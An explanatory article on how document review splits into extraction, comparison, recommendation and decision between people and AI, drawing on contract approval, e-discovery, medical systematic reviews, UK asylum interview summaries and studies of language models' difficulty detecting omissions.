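# Dividing the work between people and AI in document review

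## What document review is and the four steps it contains

Document review means reading documents to reach a decision about them. A company reads a contract to decide whether to sign it, and an insurer reads a claim to decide whether to pay. Lawyers often use the term more narrowly, for sorting the papers and emails relevant to a lawsuit or merger. The wider sense is more useful because the same few kinds of work recur whenever a decision depends on what a document says.

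Document review has four steps: extraction, comparison, recommendation and decision. AI systems now do part of this work. Asking whether they can do "document review" is too coarse, because a system may find a figure reliably and still recommend the wrong response to it.

### Three kinds of review

Contract approval is the most familiar kind. UConn Health, the University of Connecticut's medical center, tells its staff that "review", "approval" and "signature" are different things. The department that wants the contract and specialists, such as IT staff for software, read and comment on the draft. They must then agree to go ahead, as must the board of directors for higher-value contracts. No one signs until they have all agreed, and most employees, including quite senior ones, have no authority to sign.

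University Hospital's *Procurement and Purchasing and Delegation of Authority to Contract* (2019), the policy of a public hospital in New Jersey, sets similar rules based partly on a contract's value. Lawyers must review a contract before anyone signs it, unless it is worth less than $1.5 million and follows an approved template without material changes. If it is worth $1.5 million or more, a finance and audit committee must first recommend it and the board must approve it, except in emergencies.

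Litigation involves many more documents. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) explains that the party receiving a request must hand over every responsive document, meaning every document relevant to the request, important or not. The party may hold back privileged documents, such as letters between a client and a lawyer. Judging privilege takes legal expertise, so it often happens in a separate review of the documents already marked as responsive.

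Traditionally, junior attorneys read the documents one at a time and tagged each one. Reviewers in one 2006 research exercise averaged about 25 documents an hour. At that rate, a million documents would take about 40,000 hours. Courts can penalize a party for handing over too little or for overwhelming the other side with irrelevant material, but they expect only reasonable and proportionate effort.

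In medicine, a systematic review gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results. Its conclusion depends on which studies the reviewers decide are eligible. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes such reviews, sets rules for this decision in *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)*. At least two people must judge each study independently, and they must agree in advance how to settle disagreements. They must also give a reason for leaving out any study that a reader might expect to find.

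### The four steps

The table defines each step by its input and output. A standard, in the second row, is the written rule, policy or list of criteria that reviewers check documents against.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Documents, and a list of items to look for | What the documents say about each item, with the place it came from, or a note that nothing turned up |
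| Comparison | The extracted facts or a whole document, plus a standard, a checklist or another document | Matches, conflicts and gaps |
| Recommendation | The results of the comparison, and anything else that bears on the case | A proposed outcome with reasons, which binds nobody yet |
| Decision | The recommendation, the material behind it, and the authority to act | A settled case with consequences outside the review: a signed contract, a paid claim, an email in the opponent's hands |

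People who do these steps in their heads rarely notice where one ends and the next begins. A lawyer sees a low figure in a contract and thinks "too low" as if that were a single step. The steps are easier to tell apart in software, because a designer can give neighboring steps to different programs.

Much of the recent software relies on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given a contract and a question in ordinary language, a model generates an answer one prediction at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the answer agrees with the contract.

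*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks non-disclosure agreements, contracts that require the parties to keep information secret, against a company's negotiating policy. Before any contract arrives, the system uses a language model to help turn each policy into a logical formula made of small true-or-false statements, and prepares a question for each statement. While a contract is under review, the system uses a language model only for extraction.

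One rule concerns secrets that a party passes on orally and must then confirm in writing. The company objects if the deadline for that confirmation is longer than ten days. During the review, the language model answers only whether the agreement covers oral disclosures, whether it requires written confirmation, and whether the deadline is ten days or less. It cites the text it relied on. An ordinary logic program then applies the rule, and flags the agreement if, for example, it allows 30 days. Over ten repeated runs, 97% of the results were identical, because only the model's answers could vary. Malik and colleagues call the output a "compliance decision", but in the table's terms it is a comparison, because somebody still has to choose what to do about the flagged clause.

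Earlier work had already treated extraction as a separate task. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of contracts with more than 13,000 expert annotations. A program's only task was to highlight the passages that a human reviewer ought to look at.

Recommendation and decision are harder to separate. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that identifies problematic clauses and suggests revisions, while experts make the final decisions on "edge cases or high-stakes clauses". For ordinary clauses, if a suggested revision goes into the contract without anyone with authority considering it, the recommendation is in effect the decision.

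### One contract, four ways to go wrong

Suppose a hospital checks its supplier contracts against a rule with three parts:

- The contract must cap the supplier's liability at no less than $1 million. The cap is the most the supplier would have to pay if it caused the hospital a loss, so the hospital wants a high one.
- The renewal notice must be at most 60 days. This is how far ahead the hospital must speak up to stop the contract from renewing itself.
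- The contract must contain a data-protection clause.

Real hospitals have requirements much like the last one. Contract guidance from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) calls for a special agreement under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, when its hospital hires a third party to provide services on its behalf.

One contract sets a cap of $500,000, which a later amendment raises to $2 million. The contract requires 30 days' notice. Neither the contract nor the amendment has a data-protection clause.

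Correct extraction produces a $2 million cap (from the amendment), a 30-day notice period and a note that no data-protection clause was found in either document. Comparison then shows that two terms match and one is missing. A sensible recommendation is to send the contract back for the missing clause, and an officer with authority to sign decides whether to do so. Each of the four steps has its own typical error.

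The mistake in the **extraction** step is to record the cap as $500,000, a figure that appears in the contract but that the amendment replaced. A colleague who looks up the cited page will find the figure there and may accept it. Medical reviewers know this problem. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) tell them to link all the reports of one study, examine published corrections, and plan how to resolve discrepancies between sources. In the hospital's case, the comparison is then done correctly but with the wrong figure, so it reports a conflict that does not exist. The contract may still go back to the supplier, as it should, but with a request to raise a cap that the supplier has already raised.

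In the comparison step, the reviewer can miss an absent clause. Here, the reviewer reports that the cap and the notice period pass but gives no result for the third part of the hospital's rule. This omission is hard to catch because every line in the list of results is correct. To find it, a colleague has to start from the hospital's rule and check that each of its three parts has a result.

In the **recommendation** step, an error would be to note the gap but propose approval, even though the extracted facts and the comparison are both right. Perhaps whoever wrote the recommendation let the generous cap make up for the missing clause, which the rule doesn't allow. Checking the extracted facts again would not reveal the error, which shows only when someone reads the proposal next to the results of the comparison.

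At the decision step, the officer may read a summary and sign without opening the contract. This habit is hard to notice because the outcome may still be good if the earlier work was sound. But the approval offers little protection against the $500,000 figure or the overlooked clause, because the summary would contain the same mistake.

### Counting the errors

Two measures describe how well a search across many contracts has gone. Suppose the hospital has 200 contracts on file and 20 of them lack a data-protection clause. A system flags 25 contracts, and 16 of those actually lack the clause.

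Recall is the share of relevant items that were flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 16 of 25, or 64%. Someone will have to read the nine contracts flagged by mistake, but nobody plans to open the 175 unflagged contracts, which include the four that were missed.

It is easy to improve either recall or precision alone. A system that flags all 200 contracts has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. A system that flags only the most obvious contract, and is right, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. In litigation, a party can be penalized for handing over too little, which is a recall problem, or too much, which is a precision problem.

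Recall is also the harder of the two to measure, because somebody has to know or estimate how many contracts lacked the clause. Both measures assume there is a right answer. There usually is one for a missing clause, but there may not be for a recommendation, since two competent lawyers can disagree about whether to send a contract back.

### Performer, checker and decision-maker

The performer is whoever first does a step, the checker is whoever tests the result, and the decision-maker is whoever has authority to settle the case. Performers and checkers can be people or machines and can change from one step to the next. For example, an AI system might extract the hospital's figures while a contracts assistant checks them against the amendment. The officer who signs is the decision-maker, even if they did none of the reading.

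Institutions combine these roles in different ways. Cochrane has two people judge the same study without conferring, so both are performers and the agreement between them is the check. Cochrane says this duplication reduces mistakes and makes it less likely that one person's biases shape the selection. It recommends the same for extraction in its training slides (Cochrane, 2022). For large contracts at University Hospital, a committee acts as performer by making a recommendation, and the board decides.

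The hospital's policy also separates a task from responsibility for it. An officer may delegate the signing of a contract in a written memorandum but remains responsible for the contract. Similarly, in American litigation, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires an attorney of record, or the party personally if it has no lawyer, to sign each response to a discovery request. The signature certifies that the response was made after a "reasonable inquiry". In a large case the attorney cannot have read every document, but signing makes the attorney responsible for how other people or their software reviewed them.

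### An older model of dividing work with machines

Engineers were splitting tasks between people and machines long before language models. The best-known scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the work a machine might take over into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation.

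The first half of the model fits document review fairly well. Extraction is mostly information acquisition, and comparison is a form of information analysis. Extraction can also take some analysis, such as working out that an amendment replaces an earlier figure.

Decision and action selection spans two steps of document review, proposing an outcome and choosing one, and institutions such as University Hospital assign these steps to different people. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which uses the same four functions, notes that a system may recommend an action and leave the final selection to a human. Action implementation does not quite match the decision step. Signing a contract both makes the choice and carries it out, whereas an insurer can decide to pay a claim on Monday and send the money on Friday.

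The more useful part of the model is that each function can have its own degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), which applies the model to information extraction, reproduces a ten-level scale that grew out of earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. Near the bottom of the scale, the computer offers a person every available option, and a little higher it narrows them to a few. The hospital could therefore automate the four steps to different degrees, letting software extract the figures unaided, using fixed rules for the comparison, asking a language model for a draft recommendation that a lawyer rewrites, and leaving the decision entirely to people.

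To choose those degrees of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a design first by its effects on human performance, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They also warn that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. Critics think that lists of levels hide this change. *Discovering the Sweet Spot* cites Dekker and Woods, who object that such lists make design look like a magic trick and assume that technology can substitute for people.

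Sheridan also came to doubt that dividing functions between humans and machines could become a science. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he says such a science may be "an unachievable objective" and expects design to remain largely a matter of experience and trial and error. If he is right, the model can help a hospital list its options, but the hospital will have to test them on its own contracts, with the people who will do the checking.

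## Extracting facts from documents

Extraction has five steps: reading the file, locating the right passage, interpreting it, recording the value, and linking the value to its source. Both people and AI systems make mistakes at each step.

Most of the measurements come from medicine. Systematic review teams often have two people extract the same facts from each study, and researchers can test software against the answers the two people agree on. Results from medical papers may not apply exactly to contracts or insurance claims, but the five steps are the same.

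### From the page to the record

A scanned page is a picture of text, so software must first identify the characters, and it can mistake a 3 for an 8 or lose track of which column a number belongs to. Tests of AI extraction can leave this problem out. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI tools with human extractors on 30 medical articles, but it excluded scanned files and did not test the tools on graphs, from which the human extractors had sometimes measured values. Even in clean files, tables caused errors, and every item that both tools got wrong was in a table. A person can see that a page is illegible and ask for a better copy, but people get tired and usually pay less attention to the later pages of a long document.

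Once the file is readable, the main risk is overlooking the passage that contains the fact. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested three language models on 58 clinical trials. The models usually recorded facts correctly but left out many. Instructions that named the exact measurements, such as bone density at the hip, raised recall by up to 15%. A person or a model can also stop reading too soon, for example by recording a hospital's $500,000 cap without reaching the amendment that raised it.

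Some items are much harder for AI to interpret than others. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, cites an evaluation in which some models were highly accurate on the size of each group in a trial. On means and standard deviations, accuracy was as low as 24% to 56%, depending on the model and the item. A trial has only a few group sizes, but it may report a mean for each group at several dates, and the reviewer wants only one of them. Similarly, in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, the AI never got a study's country wrong, but it was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after a COVID infection people had joined the study.

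People make typing errors when they record a value. A language model seldom mistypes, but it can record a value that the document does not contain. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted seven invented or distorted results in 180 extractions. In five of these, at least one value appeared nowhere in the article. In another, the tool put a real figure under the wrong name, and in the last it did the right calculation with the wrong figures.

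The final step is to record where the value came from. A person in a hurry may write down only the name of the document, or nothing. An AI system will supply a quotation if asked, but the quotation may not be in the document. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a system that searches the source paper for each quoted excerpt. About 70% of the values it extracted were correct and backed by at least one excerpt that appeared in the paper, compared with 53% to 56% when a model did the whole task from a single instruction. Someone still has to judge whether the excerpt supports the value.

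### How often people get it wrong

Human extraction is error-prone. *EviSearch* (2026) cites a large audit of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The auditors could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of the trials. Other researchers have reported error rates of up to 50%.

People often omit, mistype or misread data, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* warns that missed and wrong entries can survive even double extraction. If both people overlook the same footnote, comparing their entries won't reveal the omission.

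### AI extraction with a human check

The most informative comparison so far is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). It compared two processes within six systematic reviews that were already under way, so the extraction was real work. In one process, people did all the work. In the other, a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the data and a person verified the results. Adjudicators assessed the answers without knowing which process had produced them. The reviews supplied 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

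| Measure | AI, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

An average study had about 148 items. At these rates, the AI-assisted process would get about 13 wrong and the human process about 16, with roughly four major errors in each. Missed items were the most common error in both. The values that each process recorded were right about 99% of the time, but both processes missed more than a tenth of the values they should have recorded.

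The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than the reported margins of error suggest. Gartlehner and colleagues give a margin of about 0.6 points for each accuracy figure, which is what one would get by treating all 9,341 items as independent. But items from the same badly written paper tend to go wrong together. Deciding what counted as an error also took subjective judgment. It is safer to conclude that the AI-assisted process was about as accurate as the human one.

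It was also faster, by a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. Smaller tests had similar results. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers worked 27% faster when they could see an AI system's output, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. They said that even output that needed correcting helped them find the relevant part of the paper. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a small randomized trial, found a time saving of about 23%, which could have been due to chance.

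Gartlehner and colleagues tested old models (Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2023 and 2024), and newer ones may well miss less. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* is the plan for a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials of treatments for children. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month to see whether the model gives the same answers, and will test whether it can correct its own mistakes. They published the plan in June 2026, before they had any results. A weakness of the plan is that the adjudicator will examine only the items on which the two teams differ, so a mistake that both teams make will count as correct.

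### Why another study found 73%

Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research). They repeated a finished review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer using the AI features of a commercial review platform. Mean extraction accuracy was 72.9%, ranging from 57.7% to 88.5% across studies.

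The biggest difference is that the 72.9% measures the accuracy of the tool's output before anyone corrected it, while Gartlehner's 91.0% measures accuracy after a person had verified the AI's work. For the 72.9%, a reviewer compared each item with the table from the original review and marked it as correct, incomplete, missing, incorrect or in need of a human check. Only the items marked correct counted toward accuracy.

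The material was probably harder too. Gartlehner's six reviews were about treatments, while this one was about costs, which papers report inconsistently. One paper might give a total per patient and another a monthly average. A quarter of the tool's cost figures were wrong, compared with 9% of the patient characteristics.

But difficult material cannot be the whole explanation, because the tool was right on only 62.8% of the basic characteristics of each study, which ought to be easy. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, one tool completely described the design of all 30 studies and the other did so for 29. The platform, the instructions or stricter marking may account for some of the difference. For the same reason, the 18-point gap between 72.9% and 91.0% does not measure the value of a human check. Measuring that would require comparing checked and unchecked output from the same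 model on the same documents.

Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found no invented data, which they attribute to the tool being restricted to the files they gave it. That restriction may help, but it doesn't guarantee that a tool won't invent data. Helms Andersen and colleagues also gave their tools the articles to work from, and still found values that weren't in the articles.

### AI as a second extractor

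A person can check an AI system's work by looking at its answers, or by doing the extraction separately and comparing the results. Helms Andersen and colleagues recommend a version of the latter, in which one person extracts the data and an AI tool does the same independently, taking over the reading that a second person used to do. The second person then settles the differences.

ChatGPT and Elicit, an AI tool for researchers, had precision and recall of around 90% in tests in July 2024. They did worse on each review's main outcome, where one tool found all the relevant data in only 21 of 30 articles and the other in 22. The marking was also lenient. An extraction missing one data point still counted as correct, on the grounds that the human extractor would already have it.

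This arrangement is attractive because it can expose omissions. If only the person or only the AI recorded a value, the gap shows up when someone compares the two tables. This works only if the two extractors miss different things, and there is some evidence that they do. ChatGPT and Elicit made an identical mistake only once. In Gartlehner's comparison, the two processes agreed on just 77.2% of items, far less than if they had made the same mistakes.

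Anything both extractors miss still goes unnoticed. The arrangement also saves less time than having a person verify the AI's answers, because one person still has to read every document in full. Helms Andersen and colleagues tested the tools against finished human extractions but did not test the arrangement itself.

### Checking a value and checking a blank

Suppose the hospital's contracts assistant receives two results. The first is a cap of $2 million, with a link to the sentence in the amendment that sets it. The assistant opens the link and checks the sentence, perhaps within ten seconds. The second result is that neither document has a data-protection clause. This result has no sentence to link to, so the assistant has to read both documents in full to confirm it. A clause could be anywhere and might not use the words "data protection".

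Checking a blank takes more work than checking a recorded value, because the reviewer has to search the whole document rather than read one passage. This may partly explain why omissions were the most common error in Gartlehner's AI-assisted process. A person verifying the AI's answers could quickly correct a wrong value but had nothing to prompt a search for a missing one. In the unchecked output that Wang-Silvanto and colleagues examined, wrong values were more common than missing ones (13.4% versus 7.9%). The contrast between the studies is only suggestive, because their tasks were very different and people working without AI also mostly erred by omission.

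Links to the source are still worth requiring because they make it easy enough to check every extracted fact against the text. Each link should go to the relevant sentence, since a reviewer given only a link to a 90-page contract would still have to search for it. Even a link to the sentence containing the $500,000 cap would not show that the amendment had replaced the cap.

A fixed list of items is the best protection against blanks. Without one, a missing item leaves no visible gap. If the list includes a data-protection clause, the extractor has to enter something in that row, and the assistant learns more from "not found after searching both documents" than from an empty cell. Software can also look for omissions, with mixed success, as the next section explains.

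### Summaries of asylum interviews

Summarizing a document means extracting facts without a fixed list of what to look for. Whoever writes the summary decides both what the document says and which parts are worth recording. If the summary leaves something out, readers can't tell from the summary alone that it's missing.

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the British government department that decides asylum claims, interview claimants, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The department now uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which turns the transcript into a short document with a language model. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results of a pilot in two offices between May and October 2024.

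Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it. They removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information. With the rest, caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each statement came from, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. In a survey, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it.

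These percentages come from 26 replies, so the 23% represents six people. The second round of the survey drew only six replies, and the evaluators discarded them. The Home Office chose the two offices because they were available, and it acknowledges that they may not be typical and that the data were self-reported. The 23-minute saving covers only caseworkers' time. The evaluation does not say how long specialists spent reading the summaries first.

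The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the pilot was a weak test of that. Caseworkers never saw the summaries that the specialists had rejected, so the pilot could not show what happens when a bad one reaches them. The Home Office judged quality by scoring a sample of decisions with its internal system, Calibre. Government inspectors later found a discrepancy in figures from the same system. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, they calculated that 54% of decisions over one year were satisfactory, but the Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and they could not reconcile the two.

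The Home Office says its AI tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. On this view, a faulty summary does limited harm because the caseworker will also read the transcript.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), however, argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the summary shapes what the caseworker sees before the decision begins, and that a human signature at the end does not undo this. They add that caseworkers have no duty to check the summary against the transcript. That is compatible with what Norris said, since a person can read both documents without comparing them line by line. A legal opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), objects that caseworkers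 cannot trace a statement in the summary back to the transcript. Asylum seekers cannot correct the summary, because nobody shows it to them or tells them it exists.

The dispute is largely about how the summary saves 23 minutes. It could remind caseworkers of the case so that they get through the transcript faster, which is how some of those in the pilot described it. It could also lead them to skim or skip pages, in which case it has replaced part of the reading, whatever the rules require. The evaluation has no figures on how much of the transcript caseworkers read. It relies on interviews with 11 of them, none of whom thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are not always good judges of what has influenced them. Caseworkers are also under pressure to skip pages, as 84% of them said in the inspectors' 2025 survey that senior managers put quantity first.

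The tool went into operation on April 27, 2026. A week earlier, Norris had answered a question in Parliament about error rates by citing the 9% and 23% from the 2024 pilot. Three days before the launch, the department was asked how it would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. In a reply on April 28, Norris mentioned the duty to read all the evidence, regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and a feedback system that was still being set up. Norris did not mention having a specialist read each summary first. In October, the Home Office said that it regularly evaluates its AI tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relayed a report in the *Guardian*.

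## Comparing documents with a standard or with each other

The hospital can make three kinds of comparison. It can compare a value with a threshold, such as a $2 million cap with the required minimum of $1 million. It can compare a contract with a list of what it must contain, such as a data-protection clause. It can also compare one document with another, such as the draft it sent a supplier with the version the supplier returned. Deciding whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit is also a comparison, but lawyers do it on such a large scale that it needs its own section.

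### What ordinary software can do exactly

Comparing a value with a threshold is arithmetic, so neither a person nor a language model needs to do it. Once the cap is recorded as a number, a one-line program can test whether it is at least $1 million and will give the same answer every time. The same goes for adding up invoices and for checking that one date falls after another or that two reference numbers match.

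Software can also compare two versions of a text and list every word or line that someone added, removed or changed. If a supplier deletes the data-protection clause from the hospital's draft, the deletion will be on the list. This kind of program, called a differencing program, can't identify which changes matter, so someone still has to read the list. The program also works badly if the supplier has rearranged the whole contract, because then almost everything counts as a change.

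These methods still depend on correct extraction, as the example of the outdated $500,000 cap showed. And if a contract caps liability at "twice the annual fees", someone has to work out the fees before there is a number to test.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for handling claims to a Portuguese government program from people who had made their homes more energy-efficient. The program received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven supporting documents each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracted values from the invoices and certificates, and the system compared them with what the applicant had entered. Ordinary code made some comparisons, such as whether one date was later than another, and GPT-4o made others. If the values matched, the system marked the field as needing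 no verification; otherwise, it marked the field for a manual check.

In a test on 200 applications with about 7,000 fields, 76% of the field checks needed no manual work. That figure is slightly high because it includes obviously wrong outputs, such as a number with a misplaced digit, which were counted because a reviewer would see the mistake at once. Marques and colleagues rated 88% of the outputs as accurate and report that the system rarely missed a real discrepancy.

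Reviewers' productivity rose by only about 20%, partly because they had plenty of other work to do on each application. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. This may mean that reviewers made fewer mistakes, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

### Why models overlook what is missing

Comparing a document with a list of required contents is harder to automate, because it requires noticing what isn't there. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) first showed how badly language models do this in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The test has 4,302 of these puzzles, and a simple differencing program could solve them all.

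The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code, where no model scored above 40%. Deletions were harder to find when there were fewer of them, which suggests that a single missing clause in a long contract would be hard to catch.

Models were much better at finding additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems. One of them, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored 30.2% on the poems with missing lines.

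Fu and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant words anywhere in its input. A model can attend to an added line, but a deleted line leaves only its two neighbors, which look normal. To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models improved even more. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a marker that shows where to look would help almost any reader, human or machine.

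These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Letting a model reason before answering already helped a little in 2025, though it meant generating more text than the documents contained. But Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice omissions in general. Their test supplies the complete original, which a reviewer looking for a missing clause usually doesn't have.

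### A harder test, on clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models without giving them a complete version to compare with. They work at Composo, a firm that evaluates AI systems, and studied AI scribes, which turn a medical consultation into a draft of the doctor's note. A common safeguard is to have a second model compare the note with a transcript and flag problems.

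To test these AI checkers, Fox and colleagues needed notes with exactly one known fault. They couldn't assume clinicians' notes were complete, because all 98 they examined differed from the transcript in some important way. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, made sure the note contained them, and then made flawed copies. In 298 of the resulting 500 pairs, the flawed copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one.

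The researchers tried eight versions of the checker, all using the same model. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The researchers also ran two of them on a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the checker rates the flawed note below its complete counterpart, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.50.

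| Checker | Added or altered content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, eight versions | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.68 |

Even these figures overstate how well the checkers would do in real use, where there is no complete version of the note to compare it with. Given one note at a time, the most sensitive version of the main model flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, catching about 20% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagging about 2% of the complete ones. A better model therefore helps, but the gap between catching added content and catching missing content was about as wide as before.

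The obvious ways to improve the detection of omissions helped little. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised one checker's paired discrimination from 0.505 to 0.556. An automated search for better instructions produced gains that disappeared on new notes. Letting the model reason helped more, raising one version from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. But it also got better at detecting added content, so the gap between detecting omissions and detecting additions remained. Fox and colleagues suggest that asking whether anything is missing gives a model nothing specific to check.

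### Listing the expected facts first

What did help was replacing one question about absence with many questions about presence. The fuller version of this method has four stages:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate items and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
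4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This four-stage method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A simpler method told a model in one instruction to list the facts and then check them, and let it reason. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost ($0.046 a note rather than $0.45). But it produces only a score, so the reviewer still has to find the omission, whereas the four-stage method identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to a particular antibiotic.

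Most of the benefit comes from having the model check each fact separately. When Fox and colleagues gave a model a finished list but asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate answers is also a mistake, because a typical list has about 38 facts and one missing allergy barely lowers the average. On a subset of the notes, with false alarms at about 2%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same answers.

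The test may favor the method, because Fox and colleagues also built the test by listing facts from transcripts. They reply that a cruder fact-listing checker, which used different instructions and a different model to list the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the four-stage method and the best ordinary checker disagreed. The physician, who didn't know which had given which verdict, sided with the four-stage method every time. But ten notes is a small sample, and the physician was a co-author of the paper.

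Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when the fact is missing from its proper place but appears somewhere else in the note. For example, a note might leave a finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the treatment plan. Of the 57 notes like this, the four-stage method caught none and the simpler method caught four. These omissions do less harm, since a reader who reads the whole note can still find the fact.

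The four-stage method is also poor at detecting invented content, because it detects items missing from the note, and adding invented content doesn't make any item missing. Anyone using it needs a separate check that the transcript supports what the note says.

The false-alarm rates also do not carry over to notes from commercial products. In a companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination.

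The team then tried the checkers on 261 of these notes. The four-stage method caught 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but it also flagged 22.4% of those with no verified fault. The figures for the simpler method were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the earlier review missed or excluded as too minor. With a stricter threshold, the simpler method caught 32.2% with a false alarm rate of 5.2%, so anyone adopting it would have to set the threshold using their own documents.

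The companion study also shows how much an error count depends on the standard. When a model was told to reject any suspected error it could reasonably refute, it upheld 9.3% of a sample. With lenient instructions, the same model upheld 79.0% of that sample. A standard therefore has to state how serious a discrepancy must be before it counts as an error.

### The hospital's missing clause

The hospital has an easier task than the scribe checkers, because its rule lists what every supplier contract must contain. Someone checking clinical notes has to work out what belongs in each one.

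This is an advantage because models are better at judging items than at listing them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in their main series had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged one word at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. In another experiment, models reviewed answer keys with planted errors and caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

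These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared for simple rules. But the requirements for a contract are rarely as simple as a rule about double letters, so taking the list from the hospital's written standard is safer than having a model write one.

The hospital should therefore avoid asking a model whether anything is missing. It should ask one question for each part of its rule:

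- What is the cap on the supplier's liability?
- How much notice must the hospital give to stop the contract from renewing?
- Which clause sets out the supplier's duty to protect the hospital's data?

Software can test the first two answers against the limits. For the last question, the model must either quote the clause or report that it found none. If it found none, the contract should go to a person, however generous the cap is. A score of "two out of three" would hide the missing clause, just as averaging 38 facts would.

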